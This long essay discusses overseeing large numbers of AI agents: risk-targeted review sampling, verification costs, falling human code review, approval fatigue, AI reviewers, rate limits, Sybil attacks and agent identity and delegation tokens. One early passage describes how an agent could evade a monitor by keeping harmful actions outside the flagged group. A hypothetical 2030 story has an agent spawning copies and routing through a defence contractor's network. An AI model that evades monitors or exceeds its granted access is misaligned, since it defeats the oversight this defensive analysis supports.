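Targeting checks by risk can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose software flags 1% of the million actions as risky, and the flagged group contains 80 of the 100 harmful ones. One flagged action in 125 is then harmful. Checking 300 flagged actions at random gives a 91% chance of finding at least one harmful action, and about 375 checks are enough for 95%. The improvement depends on the share of harmful actions flagged divided by the share of all actions flagged. Here that is 80% divided by 1%, so harmful actions are 80 times as concentrated in the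 flagged group as in a random sample of all actions.

Reviewing the 1% of actions that the software flags is no better than choosing at random if they include only 1% of the harmful actions, and worse if they include less than that. Olsen and Goodrich warn that a poor measure of which robot needs attention can be worse than showing each robot in turn. They give the example of a security guard whose system displays whichever camera detects the most movement, so that in a windstorm the guard sees trees waving in the car park. An agent or attacker that learns what the software flags could also make targeting worse than random by keeping harmful actions outside the flagged group.

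Even good targeting leaves 20 harmful actions among the 990,000 that the software didn't flag. Reviewers would have to check almost 150,000 of the unflagged actions at random for a 95% chance of finding a harmful one. Rules can instead require a person to review every action of a certain kind, such as payments above a set sum. This works if somebody knows in advance which actions are dangerous.

### Cheap work and expensive checks

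In these examples a check takes two minutes, but some work is much harder to check. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, modeled what happens when the cost of doing work falls faster than the cost of checking it. They number tasks from 0 to 1, from the easiest to automate to the hardest, and give each task two costs:

cost to automate task i = i / K

cost to verify task i = w × t / S

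K is the amount of computing power, so doubling it halves the cost of automating every task. In the second formula, w is an expert's wage, S is the expert's accumulated experience, and t is the time until the outcome shows whether the work was right. A programming error can show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to show. A long delay makes verification expensive even if the expert spends little time reading, because in this model whoever approves the work remains responsible until the outcome is known.

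A firm automates a task if an agent costs less than a person's wage. It can afford to verify the work if checking costs less than the verification budget, which is Catalini and colleagues' term for the most the firm would pay for a check. These two conditions divide all tasks into four zones.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
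| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Code with thorough automated tests probably belongs in the Safe Industrial Zone. Corporate strategy is closer to the Runaway Risk Zone. An agent may soon be able to write a convincing five-year plan for almost nothing, but nobody can confirm that the plan was good until the five years are nearly over.

The measurability gap is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. If agents can do 60% and people can verify 40%, the gap is 20 percentage points. The gap is an imperfect measure of danger because the two groups of tasks may only partly overlap. If people can also verify 60%, but only half of those are tasks that agents do, the gap is zero but half of the automated work goes unchecked. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the danger comes not from the gap itself but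 from the tasks in the "Runaway Risk Zone", which agents can do cheaply and people cannot afford to verify.

They argue that the gap is bound to widen, but this conclusion comes largely from their assumptions. They assume both cost formulas, and computing power appears only in the first. It follows almost immediately that with enough computing power agents can do every task cheaply, while human experience still limits verification. They also assume that people do less routine work as agents do more of it. They conclude from this that experience declines and verification becomes more expensive, unless people get enough practice in other ways, such as simulations.

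Catalini and colleagues also derive more hopeful results from the model. People can verify a larger share of work if firms have larger verification budgets, experts get more practice, or better tools reveal errors sooner. If people's ability to verify stays the same, cheaper computing at first enlarges the Safe Industrial Zone too, since agents take over more of the tasks that people can check. These results follow from the equations, but whether verification costs behave this way in practice has to be measured. A tool that halves the time needed to find an error would offset some of the growth in computing power, but the model doesn't establish how quickly such tools will improve.

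Catalini and colleagues argue that a firm may give agents work that it can't afford to check, because it receives the savings from automation but may pay for only part of the harm. They only sketch this argument and leave the full treatment for a later version of the paper. Suppose an advice service saves £10 per case by having an agent handle tenants' appeals. In one case in a thousand, the agent makes a mistake that costs somebody £20,000, which averages £20 per case. A check that would catch every such mistake costs £15 per case, more than the agent saves.

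If the service has to pay for all the harm, it loses £10 per case without checks and £5 with them, so it wouldn't use the agent at all. If it pays for only a tenth of the harm, it makes £8 per case by using the agent without checks, and other people bear the remaining £18. The service could weigh the decision carefully, know the exact error rate, and still skip the checks because they would reduce its profit.

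### What happens to code review

Programming provides some of the best evidence on what organisations do when agents produce more than people can check, though it is a favourable case for oversight. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that programs can test code and that errors in code surface quickly, whereas checking legal work takes a qualified practitioner. Programmers also have an established review routine, in which one submits a proposed change to shared code, called a pull request, and a colleague normally reads it before it is accepted.

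*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company with a "2x mandate" as AI came to write about 90% of its pull requests. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of developers reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%.

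People were still reviewing more code than before. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were later 310, and the number people reviewed rose from 89 to about 211. But the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. The study concludes that the company kept up by routing work around human review, not by reviewing faster. When people did review AI-written changes, they seem to have taken them seriously. Compared with other changes by the same developer in the same month, AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance.

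The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, usually a sign that something had gone wrong, fell slightly. This is evidence against the simplest prediction, that less human review would quickly fill the code with faults. It doesn't rule out slower damage, because developers have to notice a fault before they reverse the change that caused it, and a security hole may go unnoticed for years. The company may also have kept human review for the changes that needed it most.

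*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers a wider group of 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for those with traces of AI was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but weighting the results by contributor removed the difference. A few prolific contributors may therefore account for most of it.

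The review rate fell below 30% for contributors the study calls "fleet operators", apparently those with the strongest signs of automation. Only about 50% of their pull requests had received human review in early 2024, before agents were in use, so part of the difference from other contributors already existed. Still, the decline is a concern because it's largest where agents probably do the most work. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines for every type of pull request, including those with no sign of AI.

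### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Assigning a reviewer doesn't guarantee a careful review. Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop examining requests after approving many of them. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output despite reason to doubt it. Both become more likely when the computer is usually right. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and a person reviews 200 a day, a harmful one comes up about once every ten working weeks. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would therefore make no mistakes on almost every day.

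For the same reason, a high approval rate doesn't show that reviewers have stopped paying attention. A careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of these requests. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users more often let it run without manual approval, which is similarly ambiguous. These users may have learned which tasks are safe, or they may just have tired of the interruptions. A better test is to insert some harmful requests and count how many the reviewer stops.

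Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment suggests that a computer's advice can distract people from the task it's meant to help with. In one version, the computer highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and recommended schedule changes. Participants became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. In the busier scenario, drones spent significantly longer in the queue than with a version that showed the same timeline without recommendations.

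Reducing the workload doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Cummings and Mitchell note that people can also lose track of a situation when they have too little to do, because they become bored and complacent. A person who watches one very reliable agent all day may be no more likely to notice its rare mistake than a person who is busy with ten.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job or loan applicants. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it's in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They should also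 remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 doesn't set a maximum number of systems per person or a minimum time per decision, though it does require two people to confirm a match made by certain biometric identification systems. A company might therefore try to comply by giving one trained employee a dashboard, a stop button and a hundred agents. The strongest argument against this would be that the article requires oversight to be effective and oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. A regulator could use the fan-out formula to support that argument with measurable times rather than a vague claim that someone is overstretched. A hundred agents that each need two minutes of attention after every 20 minutes of unattended work would need about nine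 people, even with perfect timing.

Many agents fall outside the article. Ordinary programming agents usually aren't high-risk under the act, and an agent that writes a tenant's complaints probably isn't either. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 also delayed the high-risk requirements, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

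### Can AI review AI?

The obvious way around the limits of human attention is to have AI review the agents' work. An AI reviewer can read every action, and its cost falls along with the cost of the agents. It can also catch mistakes the agent missed, even if both use the same model, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Catalini and colleagues similarly point out that people can confirm a mathematical proof without understanding how the AI found it. The company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* extended AI review to most of its code without having to reverse a larger share of its changes.

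The main objection is that an AI reviewer may miss the same things as the agent. If both use the same model, or models with similar training, they may misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way. Two AI reviewers can have the same problem. Suppose each misses 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 1% of harmful actions would get past both. But if the second reviewer misses four-fifths of what the first one misses, 8% still get through. Testing each reviewer separately would not reveal this overlap, because each would still catch 90% of harmful actions.

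Catalini and colleagues call AI-led verification an illusion for this reason. When AI does the checking in their model, the measured cost of verification falls and more work appears safe, but mistakes shared by the agent and reviewer increase the real danger. However, they assume these shared mistakes and give them a large penalty, so the model shows only what would happen if blind spots overlapped heavily. The overlap probably depends on the reviewer and what it sees. A reviewer built on the same model as the agent and given the agent's explanation seems likely to repeat its mistakes. A different model that sees only the original request and the resulting action has a better chance of catching them. An ordinary program that runs a test or compares a payment with an invoice doesn't share a language model's blind spots, but it checks only what its programmer thought to include.

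Human reviewers have common blind spots too, including the automation bias that the AI Act warns about. An AI reviewer should be compared with the person who would otherwise have done the job, who may be tired, or with no reviewer. For the 99 pull requests in the earlier calculation that no person read, even a flawed AI review is likely to be an improvement. It becomes harmful if it leads the company to stop human review of changes whose faults a person would have caught.

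People still have to handle whatever an AI reviewer can't resolve. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of systems with several agents. If an AI reviewer sends a person a hundred alerts in the same minute, the person still has a queue to work through, made up of alerts instead of agents.

The best use of limited human hours may be to test the AI reviewer. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, 300 ordinary actions have a 97% chance of including no harmful ones, so reading them reveals little about whether the reviewer would have caught one. If people instead plant 300 harmful actions and the reviewer catches them all, they can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of actions like those. Planting them takes hours or days, whereas random checks would take months. But the reviewer may still miss kinds of harmful action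 that nobody thought to plant.

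## Slowing agents down

Besides having people or AI check what agents send, an institution can change how much arrives and how fast. A housing office flooded with complaints could require some work for each one, such as having the sender's computer solve a puzzle. It could also charge for each complaint, cap the number it accepts from each person, or accept them all but wait a day before acting on any. People call all four measures "slowing agents down", but the measures burden different senders and require different information to enforce.

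None of these measures limits how fast companies build more capable models, which is the subject of the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* and of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If every company stopped training new models, a tenant's agent could still send four hundred letters about a boiler, because it runs on a model that already exists.

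### Making the sender do some work

A longer form does little to slow an agent, which can fill in ten pages almost as easily as one. Many websites use puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software, such as CAPTCHAs, which originally asked visitors to read distorted letters. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personhood credentials* that AI systems can now solve CAPTCHAs, and they expect agents to get better at imitating how people browse.

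Another kind of puzzle, known as proof-of-work, takes up the computer's time instead of the person's. Dwork and Naor (1993) proposed it in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* to deter junk email. For each email, the sender's computer does a calculation based on the message, the time and the recipient's address. The calculation is slow to do but quick to check. In their example, it takes 10 seconds to do and a hundredth of a second to check.

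One of their candidates is to find a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by a very large prime. Checking an answer takes one multiplication, but for a prime 1,024 bits long, no method they knew of could find an answer in fewer than about a thousand. A sender can't reuse an answer for the next person on a mailing list, because each address requires a new calculation. If each calculation takes 10 seconds, a computer that does one at a time can send at most 8,640 messages a day, but somebody who writes ten emails would barely notice the delay.

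Dwork and Naor preferred the puzzle to postage because they didn't want a note between friends to cost as much as a stamp. But the puzzle burdens a conference that notifies thousands of applicants as much as it burdens a spammer, so they added two exceptions. A trusted agent could use a secret shortcut to process bulk mail for a fee, and each recipient could list correspondents whose messages needed no calculation. The puzzle rule attaches to the action, but the exception for listed correspondents depends on who the sender is.

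Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” proves not to work*, estimated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable, and how hard it would have to be to stop spammers who steal processing time from other people's insecure computers. They got similar answers for both and compared these with data from a large internet provider. According to a post on CircleID, they concluded that any puzzle hard enough to deter spammers would also stop a significant number of legitimate users from sending their mail. According to the same post, Dwork herself agreed that hijacked computers made the scheme unusable.

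Making the puzzle harder doesn't solve this. If each message took 10 minutes of computing, an honest user with one computer could send 144 a day, while a spammer with a thousand hijacked computers could still send 144,000. *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam*, by Dwork, Goldberg and Naor, proposes puzzles limited by the speed of a computer's memory, which varies less between machines than processor speed does. This is fairer to people with old laptops, but the spammer still has a thousand times as many machines. An article on Nakamoto, a cryptocurrency website, credits the big email services with containing most spam through filters trained on huge amounts of mail and records of each sender's reputation.

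Agents weaken proof-of-work further, since anyone who runs them already has computing power. Solving forty thousand 10-second puzzles takes about 111 hours of processing, which would cost less than £6 on a processor rented at 5p an hour.

The office could still require work that software can't do, such as bringing a document to the counter. Adler and colleagues rely on the same limitation when they note that AI can't convincingly pass as a person offline. But visiting the counter is much harder for the tenant with two jobs and a sick child than for a landlord who can send an employee.

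### Charging a price

Dwork and Naor admitted that their calculation served no purpose except as a deterrent, whereas a fee also gives the recipient money. If a complaint takes £3 of staff time to read and the sender pays £3, the office can hire staff as its post grows, and people have no reason to send complaints that are worth less than £3 to them. This is a Pigouvian charge, which makes people pay for the costs they impose on others.

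Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, see the same logic in pay-per-crawl, which the network company Cloudflare introduced in July 2025 to let website owners charge bots that crawl their pages. The researchers suggest that social networks might similarly charge for each post to keep out floods of poor or near-identical content.

*The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, a blog essay, argues for prices using a simulated market in which customers look for contractors. When every customer had an AI agent, contractors received five times as many requests and the share they answered fell from 48% to 2%. Net welfare, roughly the quality of the matches minus the cost of searching, fell by 88%. Adding a price mechanism recovered most of the loss, because customers could show how much they wanted a match without messaging everyone. The essay draws on the economist Friedrich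 Hayek's argument that prices compress a lot of information into one number. A seller of oranges, for example, doesn't need to know what the buyer will do with them. Similarly, a fee can ration access without anyone judging who the sender is.

The simulation gives customers different tastes, but its published design doesn't mention different incomes. Outside a simulation, what people will pay depends on how much money they have as well as how much they want something. Adler and colleagues object to payments as a defence against bots for this reason, and because payments don't stop the most profitable abuse. A fraudster who makes an average of £10 per message will pay £3 and keep sending, while a tenant living on benefits might hesitate to pay £3 to report a broken boiler.

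The office could protect that tenant by making the first letter free and charging £3 for the second and £30 for the tenth. Or it could waive the fee for people who can't afford it, as federal courts do. Either change makes the fee fairer, but the fee no longer works without identification, because the office has to know which letters come from the same household or which senders are poor.

### Capping applications per person

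In August 2025, the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, published a policy capping grant applications (NIH, 2025). The agency accepts no more than six per calendar year from each principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project. New applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions all count, but conference grants and awards coded T don't. The limit took effect with the 25 September 2025 receipt date. University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132*, a guide for its researchers, explains that an application counts towards the year in which an advisory council is due to review it. For example, one sent in late 2025 for the January 2026 council counts towards the 2026 limit.

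NIH set the cap after finding evidence that AI tools had let investigators submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. It expected the cap to affect relatively few investigators, since not many averaged more than six applications a year. If so, the cap can prevent extreme cases but will do little to limit a general rise from, say, two applications per investigator to four.

The same policy says NIH won't treat an application as the applicant's original idea if AI substantially developed it or any section of it. If NIH discovers this after awarding a grant, it can refer the case for a misconduct investigation, withhold future awards or end the grant. NIH can enforce the cap just by counting applications, but to enforce this rule it has to detect AI-written text and decide how much is "substantial".

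A cap can also restore some of the information that applications lose when they become easy to write. An investigator who can send only six has to leave out the seventh-best idea, so sending an application is again some evidence that the applicant thinks it is among their best. Unlike a fee or a puzzle, the cap gives lead researchers in rich and poor laboratories the same allowance. But a researcher with seven excellent ideas has to hold one back, even if reviewers would have preferred it to most of the applications they received.

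NIH can count applications per person because its applicants are named researchers whose universities apply on their behalf. A researcher could try to get around the cap by putting a colleague's name on a seventh application, but the colleague would have to agree and would use up one of their own six. On a website where anyone can open an account with an email address, one person can very easily open a second account under another name.

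### One party posing as many

Computer scientists use the term "Sybil problem" for one party posing as many to escape limits counted per party. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of a person who is banned from a platform for using an agent to post spam and then opens more accounts. Adler and colleagues note that email addresses, phone numbers and even hardware security keys aren't scarce enough to show that two users are different people.

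In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur showed how hard it is to stop one party from posing as many without an authority that vouches for each participant. He considered a network in which a computer knows others only through their messages. It could test whether two identities belong to different parties by setting each a task that takes up most of one party's resources, such as a proof-of-work puzzle. But an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can present at least ρ identities. Because the puzzle measures only computing power, someone with a hundred times the power of the weakest legitimate computer on the network can pass for a hundred people.

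The computer must also test everyone at the same time. If it tests them one after another, the attacker can use one machine to solve each puzzle under a different name, and so create as many identities as they like.

References from existing members don't solve the problem either. If the housing office accepts any new tenant whom three registered tenants vouch for, three colluding tenants can register any number of invented neighbours. One attacker with enough computing power to pass as three people can do the same.

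Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half of the papers it covered either recommended certification by a trusted authority or stated the problem without solving it. According to the survey, the authority must ensure that each party gets exactly one identity, but Douceur didn't explain how.

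This is the strongest argument for settling identity before imposing caps, but to enforce a cap, the office only has to know whether two letters come from different people, not who they are. Adler and colleagues propose a personhood credential that would make this possible. An issuer gives each person at most one, and the holder can prove to a website that they have one without revealing which. A limit of six per credential would then work even for anonymous users, unless people sell or lend their credentials. To discourage this, Adler and colleagues would make holders verify themselves again from time to time.

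### Delaying what agents do

Financial markets have used delays against fast automated traders for years. IEX, an American stock exchange, passes incoming orders through a long coil of fibre-optic cable that delays them by 350 microseconds, about a third of a millisecond. Some orders on IEX follow the best price on other exchanges. Without this "speed bump", a very fast trader could see that price change and trade against those orders at the old price before IEX had updated them. The delay gives IEX's software time to update the orders, but it is far too short for a person to review anything.

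Circuit breakers halt trading when prices move too far. During the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, heavy automated selling drove down the price of E-Mini futures, which track the S&P 500 share index, until the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's systems paused trading in them for five seconds. Staff of the two main US market regulators later reported that selling pressure eased during the pause, buyers returned, and the price soon began to recover. The exchange didn't need to know who was selling or why. The regulators' staff took almost five months to report that. But the pause covered only E-Mini trading, and many individual shares kept falling, with some selling for a penny.

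Longer halts give people time to think, which was one reason a presidential task force recommended circuit breakers after the 1987 crash. Under current US rules, share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, except near the end of the day. These halts occurred four times in March 2020.

A halt can also make things worse if traders see it coming. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt when its main share index fell 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. The index reached both limits on the first day and again three days later, apparently partly because people rushed to sell before trading stopped. The regulator dropped the scheme after four trading days. Agents that know an office is about to stop accepting complaints might similarly send all of theirs at once.

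The case for delaying AI agents' actions is strongest when they are hard to undo. If a bank holds an agent's large payments for an hour, the customer can cancel a mistaken one before the money has gone. But the delay doesn't reduce the number of payments to check. At two minutes each, checking 30 payments a day takes one hour, and checking 3,000 takes a hundred. If unchecked payments go ahead when the hour runs out, as the drones' attacks did in Cummings and Mitchell's most automated version, most of the 3,000 get through unseen. If the bank cancels them instead, legitimate payments such as the customer's rent may not arrive.

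Waiting is also much less of a burden for agents than for people. Shahidi and colleagues point out that an agent is constrained mainly by the cost of computing rather than by time, so it could start negotiating in January 2026 for a holiday rental in summer 2027 and continue for months. Delaying every complaint by a day would hardly affect an agent that files them in bulk, but it would leave a tenant with a broken boiler without heating for another night.

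### Limits for senders nobody can identify

Services can both identify agents and slow them down. Shahidi and colleagues expect websites to offer agents separate interfaces that authenticate each agent, limit how often it makes requests and state prices in a form software can read. Adler and colleagues want services to be able to limit activity per credential. In both designs, identification lets a service slow whoever sent 40,000 letters without slowing everyone else.

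But identification takes time to set up and has drawbacks. Shahidi and colleagues say that schemes to prove that users are unique people would need mass adoption to be transformative. They also give an example of a legitimate use of anonymity. Disney bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously so that sellers wouldn't raise their prices. A tenant whose landlord is likely to retaliate may have a better reason to stay anonymous. Adler and colleagues warn that institutions without a good alternative may adopt identity systems that link people's legal names to everything they do online.

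A crude limit can take effect immediately. An office that receives 40,000 letters overnight can decide in the morning to read only 100 a day, and the sender can't get past that total by using false names. Responding quickly may matter, because agents can move on to another target. *Second order thoughts on current AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that people will look for places where nobody has yet thought to use agents, and that everyone else will follow once they find out.

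The total cap protects the staff, but it does little for the tenants. Suppose 50 tenants each send one letter, an agent sends 9,950, and the office picks 100 of the 10,000 at random. Each letter has a 1% chance of being read, so on most days the office would read none of the tenants' letters.

The office could instead reserve most of its time for people who can show that they are distinct individuals, give each of them an allowance, and leave a smaller capped queue for everyone else. Dwork and Naor's list of known correspondents worked similarly. Tenants who wanted to stay anonymous could still write, and the office wouldn't have to wait for everybody to get a credential. But if agents filled the anonymous queue every night, anyone who needed a reply would have to identify themselves.

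## Tying each agent to a responsible person

A housing office that reserves most of its time for identified people has to know whose agent wrote each letter, but an agent can sign a letter with any name. The office therefore needs thin identity, the link from an agent's action to the human or organisation behind it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), which introduced the term, describes the lack of such a link in a story set in 2030. A user lets Claude speed up a home internet connection, and it starts seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI visits because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. Something that called itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had approved one of the routes, but that name identifies only a model and a version, so nobody can tell who started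 that instance or whom it was working for.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes two steps for linking an agent to a person or company. Somebody establishes who the person or company is, and then attaches that identity to the agent or to what it does. The identity doesn't have to be public. For example, an advice service that runs a tenant's agent could keep the tenant's name on file and give the housing office only a reference number. A court could later ask the service to match that number to a person.

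### What the link makes possible

The most obvious use of tying each agent to a person is attribution, or finding out who is behind an act. This matters for accidents as well as crimes. Arbel and colleagues point out that nobody can assess whether a person was negligent without knowing which agent acted and who sent it.

The link also makes it easier to revoke an agent's access everywhere at once. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, imagine an agent that looks for things its user might like but malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums. Each forum can block it, but that doesn't protect the others. If the agent gives every forum the same ID, all complaints reach the same deployer, which can shut the agent down and tell the user.

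A lasting ID can also build a reputation. A service might allow more requests from a sender whose agents have behaved well for a year. People also have a reason not to lend out an ID if the borrower could ruin its record.

Institutions can also set limits per principal instead of per agent. Suppose the housing office accepts six letters a year from each sender. If it counts each agent as a sender, a tenant with 200 agents can send 1,200 letters. If every agent is linked to the tenant, the office can apply one limit of six to all of them. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues cite a US case in which one person defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by streaming software-generated music from many fake accounts, so that the streams seemed to come from many listeners.

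### Know your customer

Know-your-customer rules require a bank to establish who a customer is before it opens an account, so that investigators can later connect a suspicious payment to a person. Arbel and colleagues compare thin identity to these rules. They add that if governments licensed agents for work such as finance or medicine, customers and inspectors would need a way to connect each agent to a licensed provider.

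The comparison with banks is weaker when there are many agents to check. A bank can check each new customer because opening an account is slow and fairly rare. Arbel and colleagues estimate that starting a new instance is millions of times easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a company. Checking every instance would be hopeless, so somebody has to check the principal once and let the principal's agents carry proof of that check.

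It is also hard to move a large sum without a bank, so the law can place the duty on banks. But an agent can run on a home computer without any company in the middle. The closest equivalent to the bank is then the service the agent tries to use, such as an airline or the housing office, which can turn away agents without credentials.

### An agent books a flight

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether it is allowed. The OpenID Foundation develops standards for signing in online, and a paper written for it, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), explains how both processes could work for agents. Suppose a traveller wants an agent to book a return flight to Lisbon for no more than £300.

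1. The traveller signs in with an identity provider, such as her employer or the company that runs her email.
2. She approves a limited delegation. The agent may search for flights and buy one return ticket to Lisbon, for up to £300, before midnight on Friday. A server issues a token (a short piece of signed data) that sets out these limits and names both her and the agent.
3. The agent takes the token to the airline's booking service, along with a credential of its own to prove that it is the agent named in the token. The service checks both.
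4. The agent starts a sub-agent to compare prices and gives it a narrower token, which allows searches until Thursday and no purchases.
5. The booking service logs every request with the whole chain behind it: the traveller, the booking agent and, for searches, the sub-agent.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, compare delegating authority to an AI agent with letting an app read an online calendar, which people already do through a standard called OAuth without giving the app their password. For an agent that books flights, they recommend that the booking service store the traveller's card and enforce the spending limit. If the traveller instead pasted her card number into the agent's instructions and told it to keep to a budget, she would be relying on the agent to obey.

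The fourth step, which is less familiar, concerns the delegation chain that runs from the traveller through the agents to the purchase. Each link should carry no more authority than the one before. The agent can ask the server for a narrower token each time, which takes longer but keeps control in one place. Or it can use a format such as Macaroons or Biscuits, which lets whoever holds a token add restrictions without contacting anyone. A sub-agent can't remove those restrictions. However, the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the choice of limits may depend on a model. The cryptography guarantees that the sub-agent's token is no broader than the agent's, but the agent may still have given it more authority than the job required.

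Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as South describes it, the traveller signs one "mandate" for the general instruction and another for the particular purchase. The agent can produce the second itself if she has authorised this in advance and the purchase meets her conditions exactly. But somebody could copy a signed mandate and present it again, so a £300 approval used three times would cost her £900. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes research that prevents this by making each approval work only once.

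### Cancelling a delegation

If the traveller cancels her trip on Wednesday, the booking agent loses its access, but the sub-agent may still have a token that works until Thursday. South calls this a largely unsolved problem for tokens whose permissions agents can narrow without contacting a server, because there is no clear way to pass the cancellation down the chain.

Even with a short expiry time, a token can let a fast agent make many unauthorised requests. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, draws on an analysis by Parakhin in which the number of these requests grows with the agent's speed multiplied by the life of the token. An agent that makes 10 requests a second with a 15-minute token could make up to 9,000 after its user withdraws permission. If the token is instead limited to 50 uses, the agent can make at most 50 requests, however fast it works.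 But if each sub-agent gets its own 50 uses, a hundred sub-agents could still make 5,000 requests.

Cancelling permissions can also go too far when several people share an agent. If one of two colleagues leaves the company, the agent should lose the permissions that only she gave it and keep those that the other colleague also gave it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system, VERA, that does this by tracing every route through which an agent received its authority.

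The limits can disappear even without an attacker or a cancellation. Tallam describes a business platform that was supposed to confine each user's session to one workspace. When this failed, the software silently fell back to a sign-in that covered the whole system. The platform still identified the user but no longer applied the limits. In another fault, the platform reported that a user had successfully entered a workspace even though the step that should have set the limits had failed. Both faults came from ordinary engineering decisions. Two examples from one platform don't establish how common such faults are, but they suggest that a service should refuse a request when any link in the chain is missing.

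A complete list of the agents involved may also not be enough. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a consumer-credit business that used several agents to process applicants. American law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the actual main reasons. When one agent asked another to retrieve documents and the result influenced the outcome, it was unclear from the records which agent had made the decision. The business had to record what the agents passed to each other, because knowing which agents took part didn't explain why an applicant was rejected.

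### When the agent borrows a password

The traveller could skip all five steps by giving the agent her password. South calls this impersonation, because the airline sees only her. If a £3,000 ticket to Sydney appears on the account, the airline can't tell from its log whether she or the agent bought it. The agent can also do anything else she can, such as spend her air miles or close the account. To stop the agent, she has to change the password, which locks out every other agent and app that uses it.

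The airline also loses information about what the agent can't do. South, Marro and colleagues give the example of a doctor's agent that signs in to a patient portal with the doctor's details. The portal treats it as a doctor and gives it a specialist's video assessment, which the agent can't process because it only reads text. The agent makes a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks the standard warning that the diagnosis didn't use all the available information. If the sign-in had identified the user as a text-only agent, the portal could have prompted a person to watch the video.

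An agent that uses a person's password is still linked to that person. If the housing office allows six letters per tenant, letters that an agent sends from the tenant's account count towards the six, and the office may not care who wrote them. But the link isn't enough when somebody has to tell the tenant's own acts from the agent's, or one agent's from another's.

Companies' version of the shared password is the service account, a login for software instead of an employee. Guda and colleagues describe agents that carried out know-your-customer checks, which verify customers' identities, through service accounts with far more access than any of their tasks required. Auditors found permissions that nobody could justify, because the company's system for granting access assumed that every user was an employee with a job description.

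An agent can also work through a browser where its user is already signed in, clicking buttons as a person would. South considers it nearly impossible for a website to distinguish such an agent from its user. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, complaining that the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser shopped from customers' accounts while appearing to be an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argued that an agent acting on a customer's instructions has the same rights as the customer. In March 2026 a federal judge in California issued a preliminary order against Perplexity, reasoning that a customer's permission is not the same as Amazon's, but an appeals court then put the order on hold.

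As the dispute shows, the flight example assumes that the airline accepts agents. The traveller agreed to let the agent act for her, but the airline may never have agreed to deal with agents. A rule requiring agents to identify themselves would let customers delegate openly, but it would also let a large shop block every agent except its own.

### Who vouches for the agent?

The token in the flight example covers one task. Other designs would identify agents more generally, and they differ in who vouches for the agent and how much information the service receives.

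In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues propose that the deployer give every instance an ID, with one part for the system and one for the instance. The ID would link to documentation, past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. In their main example, a user has an agent make scam calls through sub-agents run by several different companies. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID, and investigators follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that police could probably also trace the calls through internet addresses, so IDs might only save time here. Users could also break the chain by copying one instance's instructions into another by hand.

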